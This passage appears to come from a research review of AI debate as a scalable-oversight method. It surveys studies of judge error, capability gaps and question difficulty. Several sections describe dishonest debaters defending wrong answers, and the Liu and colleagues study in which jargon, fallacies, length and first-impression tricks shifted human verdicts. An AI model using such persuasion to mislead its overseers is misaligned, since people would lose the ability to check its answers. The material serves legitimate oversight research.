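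On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and answering alone did not clearly differ in accuracy (p = 0.11). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally accurate.

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. On the closed tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had no disadvantage to overcome, and the debates apparently only distracted it. The remaining judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, most resemble a person supervising a stronger system, and debate helped them little or not at all. A single p-value of 0.037 among so many comparisons is weak evidence of a benefit.

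Even where debate helped most, it recovered only part of what the judge was missing. Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the article directly.

### Letting the debater choose its side

In actual training, a model would more often argue for the answer it prefers than for one assigned by researchers. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined *open* protocols, in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, chooses its side. They reused their existing debates, treating as the chooser whichever debater had defended the answer that the model gave when asked directly. The model's choice was correct on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of those with images.

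In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. In open debate, they sided with the debater who had chosen its answer less often than they sided with the consultant. This made judges slightly less accurate when that debater was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide this benefit. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, but would endorse all of the consultant's mistakes. Open consultancy did produce higher overall accuracy than open debate on those tasks. For training, however, how often the judge catches wrong answers matters more, because a model rewarded for its mistakes will learn to repeat them. The overall error rate also depends on how often the model choosing the answer is right. If that model were right less often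 on harder questions, the error rate of a judge who tends to agree with it would rise even if the judge's behavior stayed the same, and a curve fitted to easier questions would not show why.

### A weaker link between rating and accuracy

Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four drafts. On the tasks with hidden articles, judges were more accurate when debaters had higher ratings, as Khan and colleagues had found. On the closed tasks, the debaters were closer together in both rating and judge accuracy, and any trend was hard to see.

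The honest side had an advantage with all five debaters, but that advantage grew with the debaters' ratings only on the tasks with hidden articles, and only slightly. Kenton and colleagues present this as a disagreement with the earlier study, where the growing advantage was the main reason for optimism. They also found that choosing the best of four drafts seemed to raise a debater's rating without clearly raising judge accuracy. This is a mildly bad sign, because best-of-N sampling roughly approximates training debaters to win. But four drafts is a small number, and the debater model chose among them, whereas Khan and colleagues had used the judge's preferences.

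### Why hidden text produces a clearer trend

Kenton and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the difference between their two kinds of task. A judge who hasn't read the story has to rely on the debaters for almost everything, so almost any difference between the debaters affects its verdicts, whereas a judge of a mathematics question can work on the problem itself and ignore the debate.

Suppose the honest side wins 60% of debates between weak debaters and 80% of debates between strong ones. Suppose also that a strong debater beats a weak one 80% of the time, which makes its Elo rating 241 points higher. If the judge cannot read the story, the debate decides every question, so accuracy rises from 60% to 80% as the debaters get stronger.

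Now suppose that the judge already knows the answers to four-fifths of the questions and listens to the debaters only on the rest. Accuracy rises from 92% with weak debaters to 96% with strong ones. The strong debater beats the weak one only 56% of the time, because on the questions the judge already knows, whichever debater has the correct side wins. Its lead shrinks to 42 rating points. Accuracy still rises by 8 to 10 percentage points for every hundred rating points, as it did with the hidden story, but the trend covers only about a sixth of the earlier rating range, and sampling noise could easily hide it. The closed tasks might contain a trend that five debaters were too few to show.

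Another, less encouraging explanation is that the judge, rather than the debaters, limits accuracy on reasoning tasks. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates from closed tasks in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer. On the 12 logic questions, 11 of the errors came directly from the judge's faulty logic. Often the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information. The errors in the other 12 debates, about common misconceptions, were more varied. In half of these debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer.

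In the debates about stories, by contrast, the usual problem was that the honest debater had missed the best quotation. A stronger debater can fix that, but can do little when the judge ignores a correct objection. The comparison is loose because people judged the stories while a model judged the logic questions, and 24 transcripts is a small sample. But it fits the early trials by Khan and colleagues, who suspected that Claude 2's reasoning as a judge limited accuracy.

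These two explanations lead to different forecasts, and the 2024 results aren't enough to tell which is right. If there is a trend but the range of ratings was too narrow to show it, much stronger debaters should eventually produce a visible improvement on reasoning tasks. If the judge is the limit, accuracy will stay where it is until the judge improves, and extra strength may help the dishonest debater as much as the honest one.

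### A small replication with school mathematics

Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024), in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, looked for the trend on one reasoning task, grade-school math. They generated wrong answers with supporting proofs for 100 problems from the GSM8K dataset. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debated the correct and wrong answers in a single round before four judges, the weakest of which was also Llama 2 7B. In some debates, the capability gap between debater and judge was much larger than any that Khan and colleagues tested.

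More persuasive debaters did not produce higher accuracy. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

The experiment had only 100 questions, so it could easily have missed a gentle slope. At that size, an accuracy of 75% would have a 95% interval of about 8.5 points either way. The ratings were also a poor measure of ability. Panickssery and colleagues found signs that judges preferred debaters similar to themselves: GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself, and Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 13B. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the experiment, last of the seven. The flat line is therefore weak evidence of what more capable debaters would do. The result does show that persuasiveness, as measured by a judge's votes, can diverge from both ability and accuracy.

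### How far these debaters went

The studies contain fewer distinct debaters than their plots suggest. Khan and colleagues tested 20 debaters and Kenton and colleagues tested five, but each set came from only four models. Khan and colleagues found that the underlying model had the most influence on a debater's rating, so variants of one model are not independent data points.

Most of these debaters were also no more capable than the judge. GPT-4-Turbo was both the strongest model in the tournament of Khan and colleagues and its main judge. Gemini Pro 1.5 was likewise the strongest model and main judge in the rating experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Stronger debaters were therefore mostly closer to the judge's level, whereas the forecasts that matter concern debaters far more capable than the judge. As partial exceptions, Khan and colleagues found the same upward trend with Claude 2.1 and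 GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, which were weaker than the best debaters, and Kenton and colleagues got roughly similar results with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0. These exceptions cover a modest difference in ability, and the clearest trends among them again come from tasks where the text was hidden from the judge.

All the debaters were ordinary chat models following a prompt. Their developers had trained them to be honest, among other things, which may have handicapped the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues found that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, even when told not to. A concession reveals the answer to the judge, which makes debate look more accurate than it is. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting their prompts and choosing plausible wrong answers that a debater could defend with real quotations.

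Honesty training may have affected how fast the honest side's advantage grew with capability, as well as how large it was. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the pattern in its title, although models defending the opposite view sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. A more capable model believes the correct answer more often, so the honest side's advantage could grow with capability partly because the model more often believes that side. A system that argued equally well for either side would not show that part of the trend. Belief can't be the whole explanation, because drafting more arguments raised accuracy in the study by Khan and colleagues, and drafting doesn't change what a model believes.

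All of these models are far weaker than those of 2026, and newer judges may use debates differently. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post on code and logic problems, reports that debate helped when judges checked criticisms instead of deferring to them, which more capable models tended to do more. If so, the judges of 2024 may have ignored objections that a current judge would follow up, and the flat results on reasoning tasks could understate how much debate helps current judges. But Carro and colleagues found no gain for Claude Sonnet 4, so not all newer judges benefit.

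## What happens to debate error as the judge falls further behind?

When the debaters stay the same, weaker judges generally make more mistakes, but the benefit of debate is less consistent. In studies from 2025 and 2026, debate helped some weak judges a great deal, made no difference to others, and made a few worse. The 2024 experiments provide little evidence on this because their main judge was usually as capable as the strongest debater.

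### Separate ratings for judging and debating

A model may judge debates well but argue badly, or the reverse, so *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives each model two ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater. The researchers ran three-round debates for all 169 pairings of 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, and computed the ratings from the judges' wins and losses.

They compared these ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, their measure of general ability. They expected a sloping line with a flat stretch at each end. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all, like a toddler at chess. Above some higher level, it already plays as well as the game allows, like a perfect player of tic-tac-toe. If g is a model's general rating, its rating at the game is

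- E₁, when g is below g₁;
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), when g is between g₁ and g₂;
- E₂, when g is above g₂.

The slope α is the number of points of game rating that a model gains for each point of general rating.

This curve has four adjustable parameters, which is a lot for 13 models. The researchers therefore also fitted a straight line and two lines with a single flat end. They kept whichever fit had the lowest score on the Akaike criterion, which favors a flat stretch only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added parameters. This comparison could not detect a plateau that starts just above the strongest tested model, because no measurement lies on it.

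On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, judging skill rose with general ability while debating skill stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY's stories and on PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, both skills stayed mostly flat as general ability rose.

Stronger debaters neither helped nor hurt the judge, which the researchers expected because a stronger pair improves the case for both answers. They found this promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. The result is weaker than the one Khan and colleagues reported in 2024, when stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. The evidence is also limited, because all 169 pairings argued the same 20 questions from each dataset.

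If these lines are right, they support the suspicion raised by Wang's experiments that the capability gap is the wrong variable to plot error against. Suppose a judge is rated 1,200 and the debaters 1,275. Raising the debaters to 1,350 or lowering the judge to 1,125 would double the gap from 75 points to 150. Raising the debaters leaves the predicted error unchanged because their debating skill stays the same, while lowering the judge increases it. A curve of error against the gap would predict the same error in both cases.

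### What the 51.7% figure measures

The abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives debate a success rate of 51.7% at a gap of 400 leaderboard points. This figure describes a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. It therefore does not mean that the judge errs in 48.3% of debates at that gap.

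The chain succeeds only if every link does, so its probability of success is the product of the links' probabilities. Two links that each succeed 72% of the time give about 52%, and so do three links at about 80%. The researchers chose the number of links that maximized this product. We therefore can't infer the error rate of any single debate from the 51.7%.

The calculation also assumes that neither fitted line levels off beyond the tested range. If judging skill leveled off partway along, the later judges in the chain would be weaker than assumed.

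A single link would succeed 50% of the time even if the judge flipped a coin. The paper's other oversight games have success rates between 9% and 14% at the same gap, but a random player almost never wins those games. Debate therefore outperforms them mostly because its judge chooses between only two answers.

### Five pairs of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Three of their five pairings worked on competitive programming problems, and the other two worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. In each pairing, copies of the stronger model served as both proposer and critic.

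| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge does its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
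| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. The two small gains could be due to chance, although the experiment could also have missed a true gain of 3 to 5 points.

The three successful pairings had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's objections. In all three, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. Gemini 3 Flash judged well even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, because it only had to check a specific objection.

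*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same three researchers, illustrates this with a programming problem. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case that would fail. With n = 3 and s = 3, the program would try to build a tree that cannot exist, since the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

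In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the honest critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was zero. In its written table of checks, the judge invented a special case for zero that the program didn't contain, and it then rejected the objection with high confidence. The critic had stated the flaw clearly, so a stronger critic would have made little difference.

### Would the general gap have predicted the split?

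We can test this on the five pairings by comparing the gap in solo solve rates with the gain from debate. The correlation is about 0.57, but with only five points it would have to exceed 0.88 to pass the usual test of significance. The positive correlation also comes entirely from the two logic pairings, which have by far the widest gaps. Among the three code pairings, the gain shrinks as the gap widens.

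The result also depends on the judge's prompt. Using the first pairing's gain with the simpler prompt, 7.3 points, raises the correlation to about 0.8. An extrapolation from these data could slope up or down depending on the task, and the prompt's wording would affect how steep it is.

The critic's lead over the judge does better because it separates the three successes from the two failures. But a measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successes highest one time in ten by chance. Elasky and colleagues also looked at the judge's raw ability and at how much better the critic was at checking than at solving, and neither separated the successes from the failures. For this reason, they call their explanation a hypothesis. The transcripts make it more believable than the count alone would, but both conditions held in every success and failed in every failure, so the data can't show whether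 one condition would be enough.

In a further experiment, the researchers reused the transcripts from the first pairing but replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The consultancy score rose from 69 to 81 out of 100, while the debate score barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. The stronger judge could spot many errors by itself, but in debate the weaker judge had already been doing about as well as the critic.

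Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14 points to about 3, although debate had not become any worse. Plotted against the capability gap, the advantage has a clear slope, while debate error is flat. Researchers shouldn't extrapolate far from either trend. The post describes the results as a capability threshold for judges, below which they tend to summarize criticism instead of checking it. If that's right, error would stay flat as the judge weakens and then start to rise, and the flat part wouldn't show where the rise begins. The two smallest judges fit this description, but they also heard different debaters, so the comparison isn't a direct test.

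### The same debater, judged by people and models

Carro and colleagues varied the judge while keeping Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The debates covered 100 specific questions, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Every judge chose between two statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

| Judge | Error before debate | Error after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.1% | 4.0% |
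| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.7% | 52.5% |
| People without expertise (92) | 58.7% | 42.4% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma and the human judges were statistically significant. Two other small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also became less accurate, but not significantly.

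The human result needs some care because these people began with more wrong answers than right ones, so random guessing would have reduced their error rate to 50%. Two other groups in the study help with this problem because both started close to chance. They read debates of the same kind and answered again before discussing them with others. Error fell from 48% to 37% among the 127 people in one group and from 50% to 46% among the 105 in the other, though neither change was significant by itself.

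Across all three groups, 58 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 25 switched from right to wrong. The groups' combined error rate fell from about 51% to 41%, so the benefit looks real but closer to 10 points than to 16.

The difference between people and models is most likely due to what they knew beforehand. The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they could learn little from a debate and might abandon a correct answer because of it. The people were learning about the topics as they read. Prior knowledge would also explain why the model judges in the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues benefited so much, since those judges had never seen the stories being debated.

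Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate may work best at an intermediate capability gap. Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater to benefit, and the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate its arguments. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. But Carro's team presume that the gap was widest for human judges, who did benefit, so the size of the gap alone can't easily explain the results.

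This makes more sense if the gap has at least two parts, knowledge of the facts and skill at weighing arguments. A person can weigh an argument well without knowing the facts, while a 4-billion-parameter model can know many of the facts and still weigh the argument badly. Debate can supply missing facts but not the ability to weigh them. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly, and they note that judging debates may be unfamiliar to models trained mainly to answer questions.

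None of this made people the better judges. After the debate, they still erred more often than any model in the table except Gemma.

### Does a weaker judge always err more?

Theoretical work often assumes that debate error rises steadily as the judge falls further behind. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that a weak judge does better when two models try to resolve their disagreement than when they argue fixed positions, provided that the models' confidence is reasonably calibrated. Their proof assumes that a judge's chance of choosing the right answer never falls as its ability rises, and that a judge with no ability picks at random. Debate error therefore climbs toward 50% as the judge weakens, but never exceeds it.

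The experiments used expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers. Judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate and 62.1% of the time after a cooperative version, in which either model could adopt the other's answer. The 49.2% is consistent with guessing but doesn't confirm the assumption, because a judge who was reliably right about half the questions and reliably misled about the rest would get about the same score. Questions that divide strong models also tend to be hard for the debaters, so the judges' weakness may not be the only reason for the high error rate.

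Handicapping a good judge is a cleaner way to study a weak one. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts became less reliable, as expected. Adding a rebuttal, in which the model that proposed the solution answered the critic, made up for much of this. With the rebuttal, the model in training reached almost the same accuracy as it had with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals made no difference to their judges' scores. The effect of a weaker judge thus seems to depend on the format of the debate, and a trend measured with one format may not hold for another.

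Giving the judge more information can also increase error. An informal experiment tested this with questions about three fictional worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B were given a description of the relevant world and debated each question. The judge wasn't given the description, but could have another model check whether it supported particular claims. The judge was either Llama 3.3 70B itself or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

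| Claims the judge could check | Error, 70B judge | Error, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Allowing a few checks made both judges worse. Sometimes a judge asked about a claim that was true but slightly overstated, was told "no", and lost confidence in the honest debater. Other times, a judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater on the main question. When the larger judge could check 20 claims, it made no mistakes in 39 debates, a result compatible with a true error rate of up to 9%.

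So error did not fall steadily as the judge's information improved, but it did fall with the judge's ability. The smaller judge erred more often at every number of checks that both judges tried. The comparisons by Carro and colleagues mostly agree, though Sonnet 4 did worse after debate than the older GPT-4o, a difference that sampling noise could explain. It is therefore reasonable to expect a much weaker judge to make more mistakes with the same debaters. There is much less reason to expect error to rise steadily as the gap widens, or the benefit of debate to grow or shrink steadily with it.

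Debate error can also change while the gap that a leaderboard would show between debater and judge stays the same. In another informal experiment, GPT-4o debated questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The debates didn't help GPT-3.5 until the experimenters trained it on examples of debates. After training, it was about 6 percentage points more accurate than a version trained on the same questions without debates.

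### Can model judges stand in for people?

Researchers have a practical reason to hope that model judges can stand in for human ones. Finding a trend takes many measurements, and people are too slow and expensive to judge every combination of debater and question. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

Their results suggest that models are poor substitutes for people, at least on questions of fact. The models started with far more knowledge, and debate affected them differently. They still differed when Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to hold a false general belief about the topic and compared them with people who really held one. The people's accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after the debate, while Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the models to answer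 from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model reconciled those two instructions.

Results from different model judges also conflict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. A consultant who argued for the right answer helped both models, but one who argued for the wrong answer badly misled them. Debate gave both better protection against being misled, especially Qwen, the weaker model. A researcher using Qwen as a stand-in for humans would have concluded that debate protects weak judges most, but the small models in the study by Carro and colleagues became less accurate.

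People also have weaknesses that a measure of general ability wouldn't reveal. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one, to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit first impressions.

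The rewriting moved verdicts toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 14. No single technique had a significant effect. The 30% of participants who could tell which side had been altered chose that side less often than the others did (48% versus 63%), so noticing the manipulation may offer some protection.

If only the dishonest debater used these techniques, an effect of this size would add almost 9 points to the error rate. If both debaters used them equally well, the effects might largely cancel out. A trend fitted to ordinary debates would leave out this source of error if more capable dishonest debaters discovered such techniques first. Liu and colleagues told their models to use the techniques, so the experiment doesn't show how often debaters would use them unprompted.

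People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. However, they used only four stories and fixed the order within each, so each order was tested on a different pair of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

Their method suggests that model judges might at least be useful for finding manipulations worth testing on human judges. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the altered side and none changed away from it. The debates that passed did influence people, but we can't tell how well the models predicted this because the researchers didn't show people the rejected versions.

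Measuring the error rate itself seems to require human judges. If humans are to supervise ever stronger systems, the judge will stay roughly the same while the debaters improve, so the relevant curve is human error against debater strength. The clearest measurements come from Khan and colleagues (2024), who tested debaters of three strengths, all with the story hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues tested a much stronger debater, but on different questions and without a hidden text, so their result can't simply be added to the same curve.

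## Does debate error rise predictably with question difficulty?

No published study has fitted debate error directly against a measure of question difficulty, but related evidence suggests that judges make more mistakes on harder questions. How steeply error rises, and sometimes whether it rises at all, depends on how researchers define difficulty and which questions they can grade.

### Hard for people, hard for models

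Researchers can measure a question's difficulty by the time a person needs to answer it, the share of experts who answer it wrongly, the share of AI models that solve it, or the number of reasoning steps in a worked solution. These measures can rank the same questions differently.

| Question | Human time | Expert error rate | Models that solve it | Reasoning steps | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
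| Which tangled line in a picture reaches the door? | 20 seconds | 2% | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| What does a twelve-item bill come to after a discount? | 3 minutes | 8% | 97% | 12 | 5% |
| Which enzyme does a little-known drug block? | 15 seconds | 45% | 85% | 1 | 12% |

Debate error rises steadily with difficulty if we measure difficulty by the share of models that solve each question, which makes the bill easiest and the picture puzzle hardest. But the bill takes humans by far the longest and has the lowest error, so the same three error rates could support a forecast in either direction, depending on how we measure difficulty.

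Real measures disagree too. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of nearly 22,000 questions from six benchmarks, using the recorded answers of more than 4,000 models on each. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. The chance of a right answer is

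1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

This is the Elo formula in different units, with the question in place of the opponent. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3.

Kordi and colleagues then compared these difficulties with measures based on people's judgments or on the length of a solution. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the questions in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on grade-school mathematics but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The correlation with answer length was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a college-level exam.

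Difficulty measures based on models are limited for extrapolation because they give every question that no model solves a score of zero, so they can't distinguish a slightly harder question from a vastly harder one. The time humans take to solve a question doesn't have this limit, but Kordi and colleagues didn't test it, and most of the human measures they did test predicted poorly what models find hard.

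The judge's confidence is another possible measure of difficulty, and it needs no answer key. Carro and colleagues asked their judges how confident they were before the debate, and those who were less confident gained more from it. But a hard question would look easy by this measure if the judge firmly held a false belief.

A solve rate can also overstate how hard a question is to judge, because a judge mostly has to check answers rather than solve the question. In tests by Elasky and colleagues, the debater models solved 60–74% of the problems alone but scored 76–91% when checking proposed solutions.

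### From school mathematics to graduate science

The nine tasks in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues appear to form a series of increasing difficulty. Three of the tasks without hidden text follow the stages of education, from grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) through high-school and college subjects (MMLU) to graduate-level science (GPQA). The study charts judge accuracy for each task separately, so a reader could compare the results in that order.

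This would be a poor way to measure the effect of difficulty. Each task had only 128 questions, so an accuracy of 75% has a 95% interval of about ±7.5 points. The subject also changes from arithmetic to general knowledge to science, and so does the format. In the arithmetic task, the two "answers" are short computer programs, whereas the other two tasks use options from multiple-choice exams.

Debate error may depend most on how plausible the wrong answers are. For each mathematics problem, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 programs, then picked one that gave the right result and one that didn't. The easiest problems would have dropped out because the model never got them wrong, as would any that it never got right. For the exams, they picked one of the wrong options at random, so it might be tempting or absurd. For the formal logic task, they made the wrong answer by swapping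 "is" with "is not" in a correct chain of reasoning. A judge may easily reject an absurd answer to a graduate-level question but fall for a plausible mistake in school arithmetic.

Comparing the two versions of the graduate science task, with and without an expert's explanation for the debaters, avoids most of these problems. The questions stay the same, and the explanation makes them much easier for the debaters. But the judge can't see the explanation, so adding it changes the information asymmetry as well as the difficulty. A better series would sort the questions within one task from easy to hard and keep everything else fixed.

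### Questions that the debater gets wrong

The open debates in the same study contain a rough version of such a split. Kenton and colleagues separated the questions that the debater model had answered correctly from those it had got wrong, in effect creating an easier and a harder group for that model. Judges were less accurate on the harder group.

This is the closest the debate experiments come to measuring error against difficulty, and the result is in the expected direction. But two groups can't show the shape of a curve, and the harder group was small, with about 100 questions (16% of those in the five tasks without hidden text or images). Difficulty is also confounded with the model's own belief, because on the harder questions the model itself preferred the wrong answer and may have argued for it more convincingly.

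### Judges without a debate

The evidence is better for judges who check a solution without a debate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models attempt 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, 64 times each. They defined a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct answers, then had every model judge a sample of the solutions.

As problems got harder, the judges accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but their success at rejecting wrong solutions had no clear relationship with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues traced part of this pattern to the judges' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, the judges often compared a correct solution with their own wrong one. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

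As with open debates, the overall error rate also depends on how often the proposed answer is right. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right solutions and rejects half of the wrong ones. If 90% of the solutions to easy problems are right, the judge errs 9.5% of the time. If only 30% of the solutions to hard problems are right, the same judge errs 36.5% of the time. If it also accepts only 75% of right solutions to hard problems, the error rate rises to 42.5%. Most of the increase from 9.5% comes from the proposing model being wrong more often on hard problems.

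This matters for debates in which one model proposes a solution and another criticizes it. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that it cut wrongful acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left wrongful rejections roughly unchanged. In the invented example, a 9-point cut in wrongful acceptances would lower the error rate by about 1 point on easy problems and 6 on hard ones, so debate would seem more useful on hard problems even if the critic were equally good at both. Debates with assigned sides don't have this complication, because exactly one of the two answers is always right.

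Difficulty also affected how much a stronger judge helped. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy (averaged over right and wrong solutions) rose almost linearly with its ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first, then leveled off at about 65%. On hard reasoning problems, judges did worse than chance regardless of their ability. Extrapolating from medium problems would therefore overestimate how much a stronger judge helps on hard ones.

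Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis with an estimate of difficulty that needs no answer key, and the main trends held. So it may be possible to judge how difficult an ungraded question is, at least within the range they tested.

### Do easy questions predict hard ones?

In 2024, several teams tested whether training on easy questions prepares a model for hard ones. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers, generalized from easy to hard questions more reliably than models that produce answers. These results were encouraging for oversight because people could label the easy questions and leave the hard ones to the model. Other studies had conflicting results, and most compared only two or three levels of difficulty.

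In a 2025 study, Kordi and colleagues ran a more thorough test. They divided each benchmark into ten equal bands by difficulty, trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one band at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Gains shrank with distance from the training band, and in distant bands some models did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on nearby bands, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. There were exceptions. For example, one of the two model families showed moderate transfer on grade-school mathematics, though the other mostly did not.

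These results concern training, and none of the experiments involved debates. They suggest caution about judges trained on easy debates, since an improvement measured there might not carry over to harder ones. They don't mean that a fixed judge's error is unpredictable. Kordi and colleagues also tested newer models that had not been used to estimate difficulty. Without any extra training, these models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest band to the hardest.

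So a model's accuracy when it answers alone falls predictably with difficulty. To predict debate error from this, we have to assume how often the judge chooses correctly when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose the judge has a Rasch ability of 0 and the debaters have 2. Suppose also that a judge who knows the answer always chooses it, and that when only the debaters know it, the honest debater wins 80% of the time. If the debaters don't know it either, the judge might guess, or the wrong answer might be more tempting and win 80% of the time.

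| Question difficulty | Judge knows the answer | Debaters know the answer | Debate error if the judge guesses | Debate error if the wrong answer is tempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 30.8% | 44.0% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 45.6% | 71.5% |

With 500 debates at each of the two easier levels, sampling noise could hide the difference between the last two columns, but at a difficulty of 4 they differ by 26 points. The important case on hard questions is when the debaters don't know the answer either. This seldom happens on easy questions, so debates on them provide little evidence about it. Zhou and colleagues found worse-than-chance judgments on hard reasoning problems, which is a reason to take the last column seriously.

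### Opposite trends that cancel

An average over easy and hard questions can also hide the trend in each group. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines six tasks on which performance seems to stay flat as models grow and then jumps. The researchers grouped the questions by difficulty and plotted each group separately. On hard questions, performance first got worse with model size and then improved. On easy questions, it improved, got worse, and then improved again. The early trends roughly canceled, so the average barely moved until both groups were improving.

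| Accuracy | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 60% | 70% | 62% | 85% |
| Hard questions | 40% | 30% | 38% | 55% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

A researcher who had only the averages for the first three models would predict 50% for the fourth. Results for the separate groups would show that the flat average was misleading, though the jump would still be hard to predict.

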